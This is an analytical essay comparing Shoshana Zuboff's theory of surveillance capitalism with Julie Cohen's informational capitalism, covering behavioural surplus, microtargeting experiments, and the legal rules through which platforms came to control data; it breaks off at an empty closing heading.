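# Julie E. Cohen's informational capitalism and Shoshana Zuboff's surveillance capitalism compared

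## How Zuboff explains surveillance capitalism

Surveillance capitalism and informational capitalism are competing accounts of how technology companies turned data into power. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, set out her account of surveillance capitalism in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and Julie E. Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, wrote about informational capitalism in *Between Truth and Power*. Both books came out in 2019.

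Zuboff and Cohen both try to explain how a small number of companies, many of which charge their users nothing, became very rich and came to know a great deal about nearly everyone. Zuboff attributes this to a business model that Google invented soon after 2000 and other firms copied. Cohen sees it as the result of a longer economic change, which began before Google existed and which law helped to bring about.

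### What Google found in its search logs

From the start, Google recorded what its users searched for, what they clicked, and how long they stayed on a page. The company first treated these logs as waste and stored them carelessly. Then its engineers realized they could use the logs to improve search results. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019), Zuboff calls this the "behavioral value reinvestment cycle", in which everything users gave away by searching went into making search better for them. This benefited users but left Google with nothing to sell.

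When the dot-com boom collapsed, investors pressed Google for revenue. Until then, advertisers had chosen which search terms their advertisements would appear beside. Google now took over the matching and used its logs to estimate which advertisement a user was likely to click. In Angwin (2021), *Understanding the Threat of “Surveillance Capitalism”*, an interview with the journalist Julia Angwin, Zuboff describes the click-through rate as the first product of this kind, a computed prediction of what people will do, though only in a narrow realm.

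Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for data about users beyond what a company needs to improve the service they use. Users neither pay Google nor receive payment from it. They supply the raw material, which Google turns into predictions. Advertisers, the real customers, bid for these predictions in automated auctions that Zuboff calls behavioural futures markets. Outsiders learned how lucrative this was when Google sold shares to the public in 2004, after its revenue had grown from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion.

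The date of the discovery varies slightly between accounts. Zuboff told Angwin that it came around 2000 or 2001. The book puts the turning point in 2002, according to the Yale law professor Amy Kapczynski, who reviewed Zuboff and Cohen together (Kapczynski, *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, 2020). Another review, The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*, starts with a patent that Google filed in 2003 on generating user information for targeted advertising. The exact year matters little to Zuboff's argument, which is only that people at one company made the discovery under financial pressure and then decided to build on it.

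### From predicting behaviour to shaping it

Predictions improve with more data, so a firm that sells them has a reason to collect as much as it can. Zuboff calls this the extraction imperative, and she thinks it explains why a search company would invest in smart-home devices, wearables and self-driving cars. Sheryl Sandberg, a Google executive whom Zuboff calls the "Typhoid Mary" of surveillance capitalism, took the practice to Facebook in 2008. Microsoft, AT&T, Verizon and Comcast followed, according to The Nation. Makers of ordinary goods came next. Samsung televisions recorded conversations in living rooms, Roomba vacuum cleaners mapped their owners' floors, and the head of the insurer Allstate hoped to sell data on how people drive.

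The firms needed more varied data as well as more of it. They expanded collection from screens to streets, cars and kitchens, and to more personal details such as voice, gait, facial expression and mood. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa is one of Zuboff's main examples. By 2018 Amazon had deals with home builders to install its speakers in ceilings, along with Alexa-controlled door locks, lights and thermostats. Amazon has also patented software that detects words such as "love" or "bought" and responds with an offer.

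In the last step of Zuboff's account, firms try to bring about the behavior they predict, because they earn more when their predictions are surer. She calls the methods "economies of action". A software engineer told her that people in his field were learning to write the music and then "let the music make them dance". Some methods are subtle, such as putting a particular phrase into someone's Facebook feed, or timing a "buy" button to the rush of endorphins at the end of a run. Others are blunt, such as shutting down a car's engine when an insurance payment is late. The mobile game Pokémon Go, which began inside Google, sent players looking for virtual creatures to restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits.

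Zuboff calls the resulting capacity instrumentarian power, the power to know and shape people's behaviour through networked devices for the ends of others. She distinguishes it from totalitarianism because she thinks comparisons with Orwell's Big Brother lead critics to look for the wrong thing. Totalitarian rulers used violence and wanted to remake their subjects' souls, whereas a firm with instrumentarian power does not care what people believe as long as they do what its customers have paid for.

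### Why she calls it a rogue mutation

The book opens with a definition, which Zuboff (2020) reprinted in *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. It describes surveillance capitalism as, among other things, "a rogue mutation of capitalism" with concentrations of wealth, knowledge and power unprecedented in human history. Zuboff argues that firms still follow the old rules of competing, maximising profits and pursuing growth, but that Google added something to those rules.

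In *Caveat Usor*, a later book chapter, Zuboff says that part of what surveillance capitalism added follows an older pattern, described by the historian Karl Polanyi. He argued in 1944 that market society rested on three "commodity fictions", which required people to imagine human life as labour, nature as land, and exchange as money, each a thing to buy and sell. In Zuboff's account, Google's founders added private experience to the list. This makes surveillance capitalism the latest case of an old practice, so the argument that it breaks with earlier capitalism has to rest on something else.

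The first of her two further arguments is about mutual dependence. Earlier capitalists, however badly they behaved, needed the public as workers and customers, which she illustrates with Henry Ford's five-dollar day. Surveillance capitalists sell mainly to other businesses and treat the public as a source of supply. This is roughly what she means by "rogue." Her example of a healthier capitalism is Apple with its iPod, because the company made money by giving individuals what they wanted. Kapczynski points out that Google in its earliest years is also an example.

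The second argument concerns economies of action. Zuboff concedes that economies of scale and scope are familiar from industry and that advertisers have always tried to influence people. She considers it new that a network of devices can monitor and shape behaviour automatically, continuously and with great accuracy. Her case for novelty depends more on this argument than on the first, because commercial television also gave its programmes away and sold the audience to advertisers, so treating the public as something other than customers is not new in itself.

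Zuboff attributes all of this to people's decisions rather than to the technology. In 2009 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, was asked about stored search histories and said that "search engines including Google do retain this information for some time". Zuboff considers the remark misdirection, because search engines retain data only if someone decides that they should. Her best evidence is Google's first phase, when the company had the logs and the analytical skill but used them only to improve the service. She also names the people who decided to use them for other purposes. In 2001 Google co-founder Larry Page was already telling colleagues that sensors, storage and cameras were cheap and that "your whole life will be searchable". According to Douglas Edwards, a former Google executive, Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot", and even questioned the screen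 in the company's lobby that showed live search queries.

Zuboff says that people chose to create surveillance capitalism, and she also writes of "laws of motion" and of firms acting under compulsion. These claims are in some tension, but both can be true if the choice came first and competition then punished firms that didn't follow. That seems to be what she means, though it leaves the imitators much less free than Google's founders, and perhaps less to blame.

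Zuboff thinks the founders could have created the model only under particular historical conditions, and she lists sixteen. Neoliberal policy had prepared the way. By the 1980s, globalisation and the doctrine that companies exist for their shareholders had done much to break the older bargain between firms and the public. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Washington turned its attention from privacy rules to security, and the intelligence agencies wanted the very abilities that Google was building. Zuboff calls this "surveillance exceptionalism". She also holds that the firms thrived on lawlessness, because legislators had not yet reached the digital territory where they operated. People also came to depend on the services, which made them hard to refuse. A customer who rejects the terms for a Nest thermostat, made by a Google company, risks losing the updates that keep it working safely.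 Zuboff's later work puts more emphasis on government. *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (Zuboff, 2022) describes the whole system as what happened when American democracy "stood down".

These conditions explain why nobody stopped Google, but Zuboff still attributes the company's initial move into surveillance capitalism to a few people and their investors.

### Can firms steer behaviour?

Some of Zuboff's examples of corporate power don't depend on experimental evidence. A company that can switch off a customer's car has real power over that customer without having to persuade anyone. But Kapczynski is right that this sort of control comes second for Zuboff, who is more afraid of firms that try to influence how people think, where the evidence is more mixed.

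One of Zuboff's main examples is an experiment that Facebook ran with academic researchers on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), who reported it in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly assigned all adult American users who opened the site that day to three groups. About 60 million saw a notice at the top of their feed that urged them to vote and included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and the faces of up to six friends who had clicked it. Some 611,000 saw the same notice without the faces, and 613,000 saw no notice. The researchers then checked 6.3 million users against public voting records.

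Users shown a notice with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than users shown no notice. The notice without faces had no measurable effect. For each close friend who had received the notice with faces, a user also became about 0.22 points more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues estimated that the notice produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends, together 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population. The direct effect is only a little more than twice its standard error, which alone would be a reason for caution. But Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

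Facebook can therefore affect turnout, but this may not be instrumentarian power. The notice was in plain view, it asked people to do something most of them approve of, and Facebook did not use behavioural surplus to decide whom to push or how. Most of the effect came through close friends. The experiment is good evidence of Facebook's reach, which can be enough to change the result of a tight election (George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes). It provides little evidence about prediction, which is the part of surveillance capitalism that Zuboff considers new.

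*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported a closer test. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers inferred it from the pages users had liked. People who like "Stargate", for instance, tend to be introverts, and people who like "Making People Laugh" tend to be extraverts. The team wrote introverted and extraverted advertisements for a British beauty retailer and, over seven days, showed each style to both introverted and extraverted women.

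| Style of advertisement | Audience | Women reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Introverted | 762,197 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Introverted | Extraverted | 791,270 | 90 | 11.4 |
| Extraverted | Extraverted | 814,308 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extraverted | Introverted | 762,218 | 62 | 8.1 |

Women who saw the matching style were 1.54 times as likely to buy, but no more likely to click. In a second experiment, with a crossword app, matching raised installations by about 30 per cent, but almost all of the gain came from people low in openness to new experience. In a third, a gentler message written for the introverted fans of a puzzle game raised the installation rate among viewers from 0.32 to 0.37 per cent.

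The increase of half was tiny in absolute terms. Of the 1.58 million women who saw a matching advertisement, 238 made a purchase, against 152 of the 1.55 million who did not, or about one extra purchase for every 18,800 women. Kapczynski gives a higher rate of one additional purchase per 7,700 people, citing Benkler, Faris and Roberts (2018), *Network Propaganda*, a study of American political media. But the cited pages mention only "over three million people" and 390 purchases. Dividing the number of people by the number of purchases gives about 7,700, which counts every purchase as additional, including those by women who saw the wrong advertisement.

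Benkler and colleagues were thinking of elections and of Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that boasted of swinging them with personality profiles. They supposed that a campaign in 2016 could reach all 6.1 million voters in Pennsylvania, judge each personality correctly, and do as well as the puzzle-game advertisement. It would shift about 3,000 more votes than ordinary methods, or a few hundred at the rate for actual purchases. Donald Trump won the state by about 44,000 votes.

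This weakens the idea that firms can control people's behaviour, but it weakens Zuboff's account of why firms behave as they do less. In the beauty experiment, the retailer's return on its spending was about 410 per cent with matching advertisements and 219 or 300 per cent without them. An advertiser will pay for that difference, and a platform will gather data to supply it, even if the advertisements change hardly anyone's behaviour.

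Even the small effect is open to doubt. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the researchers had not assigned users to advertisements at random. Facebook's software decides who within an audience sees which advertisement, so the women who saw the matching style may have differed from the others in age or some other way. In their *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and her co-authors acknowledged this general risk but thought it unlikely to account for their pattern of results, and the original analysis had held up when they controlled for age. Other critics suggested that some of the advertisements were better made, but that would hardly explain why, in the table, each audience bought more after seeing its own style. The objection about delivery is harder to dismiss, since the software could have chosen different women for each style within the same audience.

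More recent work has not settled the question. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports experiments in which participants judged political advertisements that did or did not match their own level of openness. The matching advertisements kept their advantage even when participants had been warned about the targeting. This suggests that disclosure alone would not stop these methods from working, although Zuboff believes they depend on the target's ignorance. But participants were rating how persuasive an advertisement seemed, which is different from buying or voting. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026), a field study, used real advertisements on Meta's platforms and had the problem that Eckles and his co-authors had described. Meta's system did not distribute the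 advertisements at random, and the researchers got only aggregate data on who had seen them.

The older results also come from an older technique. In 2017 the researchers wrote a handful of advertisements by hand and aimed them at broad groups, using a single Like per person. A system that composes a different message for each reader, or holds a conversation, works differently, so the results from 2010 and 2017 don't set an upper limit on its effect. Measuring that effect would require proper randomisation on a live platform. Bond and his colleagues could do this because two of them worked at Facebook. Outside researchers have to buy advertisements and accept whatever delivery they get, so the companies are far better placed than anyone else to know how well they can steer people.

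## How Cohen explains informational capitalism

Cohen focuses on how information became something that companies could own, trade and build an economy on, and on what lawyers, courts and regulators did to make that possible. She agrees that firms try to steer people, but her explanation doesn't require them to be good at it.

### Why "informational"

Cohen takes the term "informational capitalism" from the sociologist Manuel Castells, who distinguishes a mode of production from a mode of development. A mode of production determines who controls the surplus and for what purpose. Under capitalism, private owners control it and pursue profit, while under what Castells calls statism, the state controls it and pursues power. A mode of development is the technical means by which labour becomes more productive. As Kapczynski summarises him, agricultural societies relied on land and labour to raise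 productivity, and industrial societies relied on new sources of energy. Under informationalism, productivity comes mainly from better ways of generating knowledge and processing information. An economy can therefore stay capitalist while its mode of development changes, and Cohen thinks this has happened.

As part of his evidence, Castells found that a growing share of jobs in every G7 country except Japan involved processing information, a broad category that includes healthcare as well as software, advertising and finance. Manufacturing changed too, as firms' profits came to depend on branding and just-in-time production.

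On page 6 of her book, Cohen says that narrower labels such as "surveillance capitalism" draw attention away from this underlying shift. Before either book appeared, she had called Zuboff's phrase important in *The Biopolitical Public Domain* (Cohen, 2017) but objected that it left out intellectual property. A drug company that makes its money from patents is part of informational capitalism even if it never tracks anyone. But the wider term covers so much of the economy that it can't explain why some firms watch their users and others don't, so Cohen needs a more specific account of platforms.

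### Three shifts modelled on Polanyi

Cohen borrows the structure of Polanyi's whole history, while Zuboff borrowed only his commodity fictions. Polanyi described how people appropriated newly important resources, came to think of land, labour and money as commodities, and moved exchange out of local communities and into "the market". In *Law for the Platform Economy*, an article adapted from the unfinished book, Cohen (2017) sets out three parallel changes.

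Intangible resources have become property. One of Cohen's examples is traditional knowledge, which intellectual property law has usually treated as free for anyone to use. Drug companies and other firms, mostly in rich countries, take it and make products that the law does protect. Money flows to those firms from the poorer countries where the knowledge came from.

Cohen argues that labour, land and money have become data. For example, a lender can sell the right to collect the mortgage payments on a house. In the 1800s the law began to let people own debts as assets, and in the late 1900s looser recording rules and an electronic registry let lenders trade mortgages quickly. Financiers then built derivatives based on them. Kapczynski goes through these examples and adds Uber and TaskRabbit, which divide work into separate jobs that software can assign.

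Exchange has moved onto platforms. Around 1900, the Sears, Roebuck catalogue could show a manufacturer's goods to customers across the United States. Many manufacturers still refused to supply it, and could do without it because so much trade was local. Sellers today find it much harder to refuse Amazon. Amazon sets separate terms for buyers and sellers and charges for better placement, and sellers can't easily check what they got for their money. Cohen concludes that platforms replace markets rather than entering them. Unlike the market of economic theory, which has no owner, a platform belongs to a company with its own aims.

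She also begins her account of online surveillance earlier than Zuboff does. In 1994 Lou Montulli of Netscape devised the cookie, a small piece of code that a website places in a visitor's browser. It made online shopping carts possible and let sites recognise returning visitors. According to Cohen, firms had previously needed an existing relationship with customers to collect new data on them, but now anyone with a server could do it. Advertisers were keen, partly because cable television had split up the mass audience they used to buy, and investors in young internet companies wanted revenue.

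Kapczynski calls this the same story as Zuboff's in a broader frame. The events are the same, but the broader frame changes who is responsible for them. Zuboff can point to a few people at Google who might have decided otherwise, while in Cohen's account so many people were working toward the same result that a different decision at Google might not have changed much.

### How Facebook controls data that nobody owns

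Facebook controls the data it has collected on billions of users almost as an owner would, even though lawyers generally agree that nobody can hold property rights in data or algorithms as such. Cohen's legal argument centres on explaining how this happened.

Cohen's explanation begins with the idea of a public domain. Most people know the phrase from copyright, where it means works that anyone may use. It has an older meaning, which is land that the American government claimed and then gave out to settlers. In both cases, Cohen says, people assume that the resource is abundant and that nobody has a prior claim to it. Native Americans were already living on the land, but the colonists didn't count their use of it as ownership. She thinks companies now see personal data in the same way, and she calls the result the "biopolitical public domain". "Biopolitical" is a term from the philosopher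 Michel Foucault that refers to the management of whole populations.

Cohen explains this in legal terms using a distinction that the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld drew over a century ago. If someone has a right, other people have a duty to respect it, whereas if someone has only a privilege, other people have no duty to help but also no right to object. Facebook has no right to be told which bands a user likes, but it has a privilege to record and use that information when the user clicks.

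American privacy law does little to limit this privilege. Most statutes cover particular industries and allow collection with consent. In other industries, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, relies mainly on notice and consent, which in practice means long privacy policies. Facebook's users, for example, consent by signing up. Cohen argues that consent has become a status people acquire by entering the marketplace, rather than something they give.

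Cohen also disputes the industry's description of the data as "raw". A Facebook "like", for example, is a preference already in a form a computer can count. She compares this with industrial farming, where growers choose varieties of corn that suit the machines.

Taking the data is only part of the mechanism, because Facebook also has to stop others from taking it. It does this in several ways:

- **Click-through contracts.** Users must accept terms they can't negotiate, and in return for access they give Facebook their data. Cohen describes such agreements as "contractual in form but mandatory in operation".
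- **Trade secrecy.** Facebook keeps its data and algorithms confidential. In the data industry generally, secrecy agreements give firms a claim against partners who break them and competitors who misappropriate the information.
- **Technical control.** Advertisers can pay to reach people with particular interests, but Facebook never hands them the data. App developers get selected data through interfaces that Facebook designs.

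Each of these would be weak alone. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, a secret is worth little once it gets out, and outsiders can sometimes get around a technical barrier. Together they amount to de facto property in data, including data about people who never agreed to anything, such as someone who appears in a friend's photograph. The control isn't perfect. Cambridge Analytica's work, for example, relied on secretly harvested Facebook data.

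Firms then turn the data into what Cohen calls data doubles, profiles that stand in for people and are traded in batches. A profile can be wrong about a particular person without harming the business, as long as the batch as a whole brings in more money. The earlier beauty advertisements fit this pattern, since they paid off although hardly anyone bought anything. Cohen thinks the main purpose is to find the prices and packages that get the most money from each group of consumers. Kapczynski also suspects that this purpose explains much of the demand for data, more than any wish to modify behaviour.

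In *Julie E. Cohen, Between Truth and Power*, a review of the book, Aufderheide (2019) admires the idea of a public domain in data but finds the analogy imperfect. Felix the Cat stays in the public domain no matter how many companies print him on T-shirts, but personal data is free to take only for a moment. After that, outsiders have to make a contract with whoever took it. Land is a closer match because a plot was no longer available once the government had granted it. That analogy is also imperfect, since two trackers on the same web page can record the same click.

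The law leaves everyone free to watch users, but on Facebook only the company and those it admits can do so. Cohen's account can accommodate this because it already includes technical control. Still, this suggests that "public domain" describes the web of the 1990s better than it describes a large platform, where running the site may matter more than any legal privilege to collect data.

### How courts, regulators and engineers gave way

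Cohen (2019) spends four of the eight chapters of *Between Truth and Power* on how legal institutions themselves changed, while Zuboff mentions a few legal protections for technology firms in passing. Companies that appear constantly before courts and agencies can fight for favourable rules as well as for individual victories. In Cohen's view, the platforms did this when the institutions were already under strain, but she doesn't claim that anyone planned the changes.

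Someone who wants to sue a platform over misuse of personal data faces several obstacles. The terms of use may require private arbitration and forbid class actions, and courts have become more willing to enforce such clauses. The plaintiff must also show an injury. Firms argue that data collection is an ordinary part of modern life and injures nobody, and judges have dismissed many cases on this ground. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must show concrete harm even where Congress has given them a right to sue. If a case survives, judges often refuse to let it cover everyone affected, or limit what the plaintiffs can find out about where the data went.

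Even lawsuits that end in a payment change little. In 2010 Facebook paid $9.5 million to settle a case about Beacon, a service that turned users' posts about products into advertising. Cohen points out that this was very little per person affected, and Facebook later used people's "likes" in advertisements.

Copyright cases went differently. When film and music companies sued platforms, courts examined in detail how the platforms worked, and Viacom's dispute with Google over YouTube videos lasted seven years. The platforms won many of these cases, but not quickly. Judges can evidently understand this technology when both sides can pay to explain it. This supports Cohen's point about money and experience in litigation, but it also means that technical complexity can't be the only reason privacy cases fail.

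Regulators had tools designed for an industrial economy. The "net neutrality" rules of 2015 required American internet providers to treat all traffic equally, but they didn't apply to Facebook or Twitter, which also decide what their users see. Competition authorities traditionally look for high prices, which helps little when users pay nothing. Consumer agencies make companies disclose information, but a platform can disclose everything required and still design the screen so that people overlook it. Cohen grants that these problems are hard, but notes that European competition regulators had made more progress on them. In June 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

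Engineers made some of the important decisions. In 1995 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a group to standardise cookies. Its members noticed the privacy problem early, and some tried to write stronger user control into the standard, but technology companies and advertisers resisted. The group wasn't used to political arguments and had trouble finishing the standard, and in the meantime the weaker version became normal practice. Bills to restrict tracking software then died in committee in three successive sessions of Congress, and in Cohen's account the delay alone was enough to benefit advertisers.

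### Free speech and "innovation"

American courts saw little connection between the First Amendment and business regulation until the late twentieth century, when the Supreme Court began to protect commercial speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using individual doctors' prescribing data for marketing. Trade associations whose members included Apple, Google and Microsoft had filed a brief supporting the data companies. The decision matters to platforms because they can challenge a privacy law as censorship if using data counts as speech.

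Platforms also benefit from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from most liability for what other people post. Congress had in mind a neutral forum for other people's views, and Cohen objects that a service which ranks and targets everything it shows is not neutral. Courts have mostly let the firms benefit from two conflicting positions, holding that ranking other people's posts doesn't make a platform their publisher and also that the ranking resembles speech by the platform.

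Data companies also make a less formal argument from innovation. They present privacy and innovation as opposites, so that any new rule seems to threaten progress, and they describe their services as laboratories. In 2014 Facebook published an experiment in which it had varied the items in users' news feeds, without telling them beforehand, and measured the emotional tone of their later posts. When critics complained, defenders answered that marketing always involves experiment. Cohen thinks this language makes manipulation look like research that should be left to the researchers.

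Cohen's evidence is stronger for the free speech arguments than for the innovation arguments. The speech arguments appear in judgments that decided cases. She shows that companies made the innovation argument and that American officials adopted the language of balancing innovation against other goods. But the officials might have held back from regulating anyway, since their statutes were old and their methods didn't fit.

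### What reviewers find weak

A reviewer for Jotwell ("The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)") praised the book for avoiding determinism. According to the reviewer, Cohen does not assume that law always lags behind technology, or that technology inevitably leads to freedom or to surveillance.

The most common complaint is that the book is hard to read. Kapczynski, who prefers it to Zuboff's, still calls it "extremely dense" and spends part of her review explaining it. Aufderheide quotes a phrase about "modulation of surveillant attention" and recommends strong coffee. The difficulty matters because Cohen wants the public to demand different institutions, and few people will get through her account of the existing ones.

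Kapczynski also notes that Cohen never defines power, even though the word is in her title. Kapczynski thinks Cohen uses it much as Castells does, to mean one person's ability to impose their will on another through actual or potential violence, physical or symbolic. That meaning doesn't fit a terms-of-use agreement well. In her essay on the public domain, Cohen borrows a better description from Foucault, "acting on the actions of others". But that covers almost any influence, and it doesn't help a reader judge whether Facebook has more power over its users, its advertisers or its regulators. Zuboff does define her own term, instrumentarian power, though perhaps too narrowly.

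Aufderheide finds the picture too bleak as well. Polanyi described a "double movement", in which the damage done by early industry provoked unions, regulatory agencies and protective laws. Aufderheide sees little of that protective response in Cohen's book and thinks Cohen leaves her remedies vague. The review also lists weaknesses in the system that Cohen might have emphasized more, including badly matched advertisements, patchy censorship in China and the slow progress of deep learning. The point about deep learning was reasonable in 2019 but no longer is. Badly matched advertisements are also weak evidence against Cohen, since on her account a platform can be wrong about many people and still make money.

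## Did technology firms escape the law or rely on it?

Zuboff and Cohen disagree most sharply about law. Zuboff thinks Google and its imitators succeeded because they operated in areas that no law yet covered. Cohen thinks they succeeded because much existing law favored them and they worked to make it more favorable.

### Zuboff's claim and Cohen's reply

Zuboff calls lawlessness "a critical success factor" in the history of surveillance capitalism (p. 104 of her book). She says that Google was able to find and claim "social territories that were not yet subject to law" (p. 103). Kapczynski quotes both passages and notes that Zuboff also likens Google to British capitalists in distant colonies. Some executives have described the online world similarly. Eric Schmidt opened a 2014 book by calling it "the world's largest ungoverned space", a line Zuboff quotes in her 2022 article.

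Zuboff does discuss some law that helped the firms, namely First Amendment doctrine and the immunity that Section 230 gives platforms (pp. 108–112). In *Reclaiming the Right to Future Tense*, an essay on the book, the law professor Scott Skinner-Thompson picks up her point that this immunity also protects the supply of behavioural surplus. Presumably a platform that risked a lawsuit over every post would have to host fewer posts, and so would have less activity to record. But both protections work by keeping other people's claims away from the firms, and Zuboff mainly treats law as something that might have stopped the firms but didn't.

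Cohen (2019) reviewed Zuboff's book in *Surveillance Capitalism as Legal Entrepreneurship* and called it "both a descriptive tour de force and a theoretical triumph". But she thought the relationship between surveillance capitalism and law was "far more complex and far more productive" than Zuboff suggested. Michael Veale, another scholar of technology law, recommended the review for its point that the technology giants are legal entrepreneurs who try to shape future rules, which people miss if they picture the companies as fugitives.

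Google relied on the First Amendment in court during the years when, in Zuboff's account, it was hiding its methods. In May 2003, a federal court in Oklahoma ruled for Google against Search King, which had accused Google of maliciously demoting its website in search results. The court held that the rankings were Google's opinions and that the First Amendment protected them. According to Kapczynski, Google has since made this argument regularly in court and has paid academics to write papers on it.

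Cohen asks why the firms succeeded, without denying that they acted deliberately. Lobbying and litigation are, after all, as deliberate as anything Zuboff describes. But many companies would like to keep everything they learn about their customers and pay nothing for it, so that desire can't explain why some of them were able to.

Technology firms got some of their legal help from people with quite different aims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, brought the first case in which a court held that software is speech, to protect an academic programmer from government limits on exporting encryption software. Cohen herself was a lead author of a law professors' brief arguing that a ban on tools for getting around copy protection violated the First Amendment. Kapczynski, who admits to having used some of the same language, thinks such arguments helped the platforms, or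 at least did nothing to hold them back. This complicates Cohen's phrase as well as Zuboff's, because other people's arguments gave the legal entrepreneurs part of their position.

### Why "nobody owns data" is a legal rule

Kapczynski makes the fullest case against the idea of lawlessness, beginning about a century before Google, when American courts held that the state could not interfere with natural rights of property and contract. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *Lochner v. New York* (1905) to strike down a limit on bakers' working hours. A group of scholars known as the legal realists replied that markets don't exist apart from law, so a government that claims to leave the market alone is already taking part in it. The realist Robert Hale pointed out that in any exchange each side threatens to withhold what it has, and that the threat works only because the law backs it.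 A grocer can charge for bread because the police will stop a hungry person from walking out with it.

Kapczynski then turns to Hohfeld's distinction between rights and privileges. If the first person to reach something may take it and nobody else may object, that is also a legal arrangement, which courts maintain by rejecting complaints. Kapczynski concludes that treating data as free to gather is as much a legal rule as making it somebody's property would be. When lawyers say that nobody owns data, they are describing a rule about who may take it. She thinks it is easy to see how Zuboff could have mistaken this for a lack of rules.

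This argument may be too broad. In Hohfeld's terms, even a person whistling in the street is exercising a legal privilege, so nothing anyone does is outside the law. If every situation counts as legally constructed, legal construction alone can't explain why these particular companies did so well. To explain that, Kapczynski needs to identify rules that changed, or that helped these firms more than others.

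Cohen has several examples of technology firms relying on the law. One is that courts came to accept "click-wrap" agreements, in which a user consents by clicking a button. Zuboff's own comparison of two smart homes shows how much this acceptance matters. In 2000, engineers at Georgia Tech designed a home that stored everything it recorded on the occupants' own computers. Google's Nest thermostat also monitors a home, but under long contracts that customers can't safely refuse. Skinner-Thompson retells this comparison to show that technology isn't to blame, but it also shows a company relying on contract law.

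Legal protection for trade secrets also expanded. A standard definition from 1939 covered information in continuous use in a business. A model law of 1979 dropped that condition and extended protection to research showing that a process doesn't work. In 2016 Congress created a federal trade secrets law. Some platforms' terms of use also forbid research into how they operate. When Kapczynski wrote, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made certain breaches of such terms a crime, though the Supreme Court read the act more narrowly a year later.

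Health records may be Cohen's best example, because American medicine is heavily regulated. A 1996 federal law restricts the disclosure of patients' records, but officials wrote in an exception for records that no longer identify anyone. The exception lets companies trade these records without telling the patients, or the doctors and nurses whose work created them. Two former Google employees founded Flatiron Health in 2012 to pool patient records for research, and the drug company Roche bought it for $1.9 billion in 2018.

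### Two decisions that could have gone the other way

Kapczynski traces the legal freedom to take data to two court decisions, neither of which concerned the internet.

Doctors at UCLA's medical centre took cells from John Moore, a leukaemia patient, during an operation he had consented to. They took the cells for their own purposes without telling him, and turned them into a patented cell line that could produce treatments potentially worth billions of dollars. Moore sued for conversion, the legal wrong of taking someone else's property. He argued that Californians already had a property-like right in their own likenesses and should have no less control over their own cells. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the state's supreme court agreed that doctors must tell patients about interests that might affect their medical judgment, but rejected the property claim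 as a threat to "the economic incentive to conduct important medical research".

One justice, who dissented in part, thought the court could have protected research by letting Moore sue only the people who knew what his cells were worth, sparing researchers who had obtained them innocently. It could also have adjusted the damages to reflect what each side had contributed. Cohen and Kapczynski disagree with the description, sometimes given by lawyers, of *Moore* as a refusal to treat the body as a commodity, because the decision left everyone except Moore free to profit from his cells. Cohen calls the reasoning "productive appropriation", in which whoever makes a raw material useful has a stronger claim to it than the person it came from.

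In the other case, *Nader v. General Motors* (1970), the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued the company for investigating him after he criticised the safety of its cars. New York's highest court held that gathering public information about someone does not in itself invade their privacy. According to Skinner-Thompson, technology companies have championed a broader idea, that people lose all legal protection for information once they expose it to anyone else. He calls this idea faulty, and *Nader* partly supports him. The court let Nader proceed with his wiretapping complaint, and it said that following someone too closely, even in public, could invade their privacy. Later judges could have used that part of the decision against constant online tracking.

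Still, it is hard to show that different rulings would have stopped Google. If Moore had won, internet companies might simply have added a transfer of ownership to the terms users click through. Many intellectual property scholars opposed ownership rights in personal data, and one of them, Jessica Litman, argued that such rights would only legitimize the market in that data. A stronger right to privacy might have done more, but consent is usually a defence to a privacy claim, and a click would probably have counted as consent. The rulings on click-wrap agreements may have mattered more than either case.

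### Google's search data, told both ways

Zuboff describes Google's use of search data as a theft that succeeded because nobody noticed in time. Google began using leftover search data to predict clicks without asking for users' consent. In a 2003 patent application, the company described how to work out information that users had left blank "because of privacy considerations". Larry Page worried about what would happen if users, lawmakers or competitors understood what Google was doing. Zuboff thinks a single law that exposed the company as a thief could have ended the business, but no such law existed.

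Cohen would start with the user's query, which went to a server that Google owned. American law gave the user almost no say over the record the query left there, and a privacy policy was enough to satisfy the Federal Trade Commission. Google could also protect its logs and methods as trade secrets, so the law protected the secrecy that Zuboff sees as evasion. Even the patent application fits Cohen's account, because in it Google asked the government for exclusive rights to a way of inferring what people had chosen not to tell it.

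Both versions share the same facts. Zuboff's better explains why this happened at Google and why Page was so nervous, since he had reason to worry about new laws even if the existing ones favored him. Cohen's better explains what happened after the secret got out. People have known for years that Google and Facebook track them to sell advertising, and the business has kept growing. Jon Leibowitz, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Obama, complained in 2022 that Congress had still not acted on a warning his agency had given it a decade earlier. If secrecy had been Google's main protection, exposure should have done more damage.

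### Whether Zuboff has moved toward Cohen

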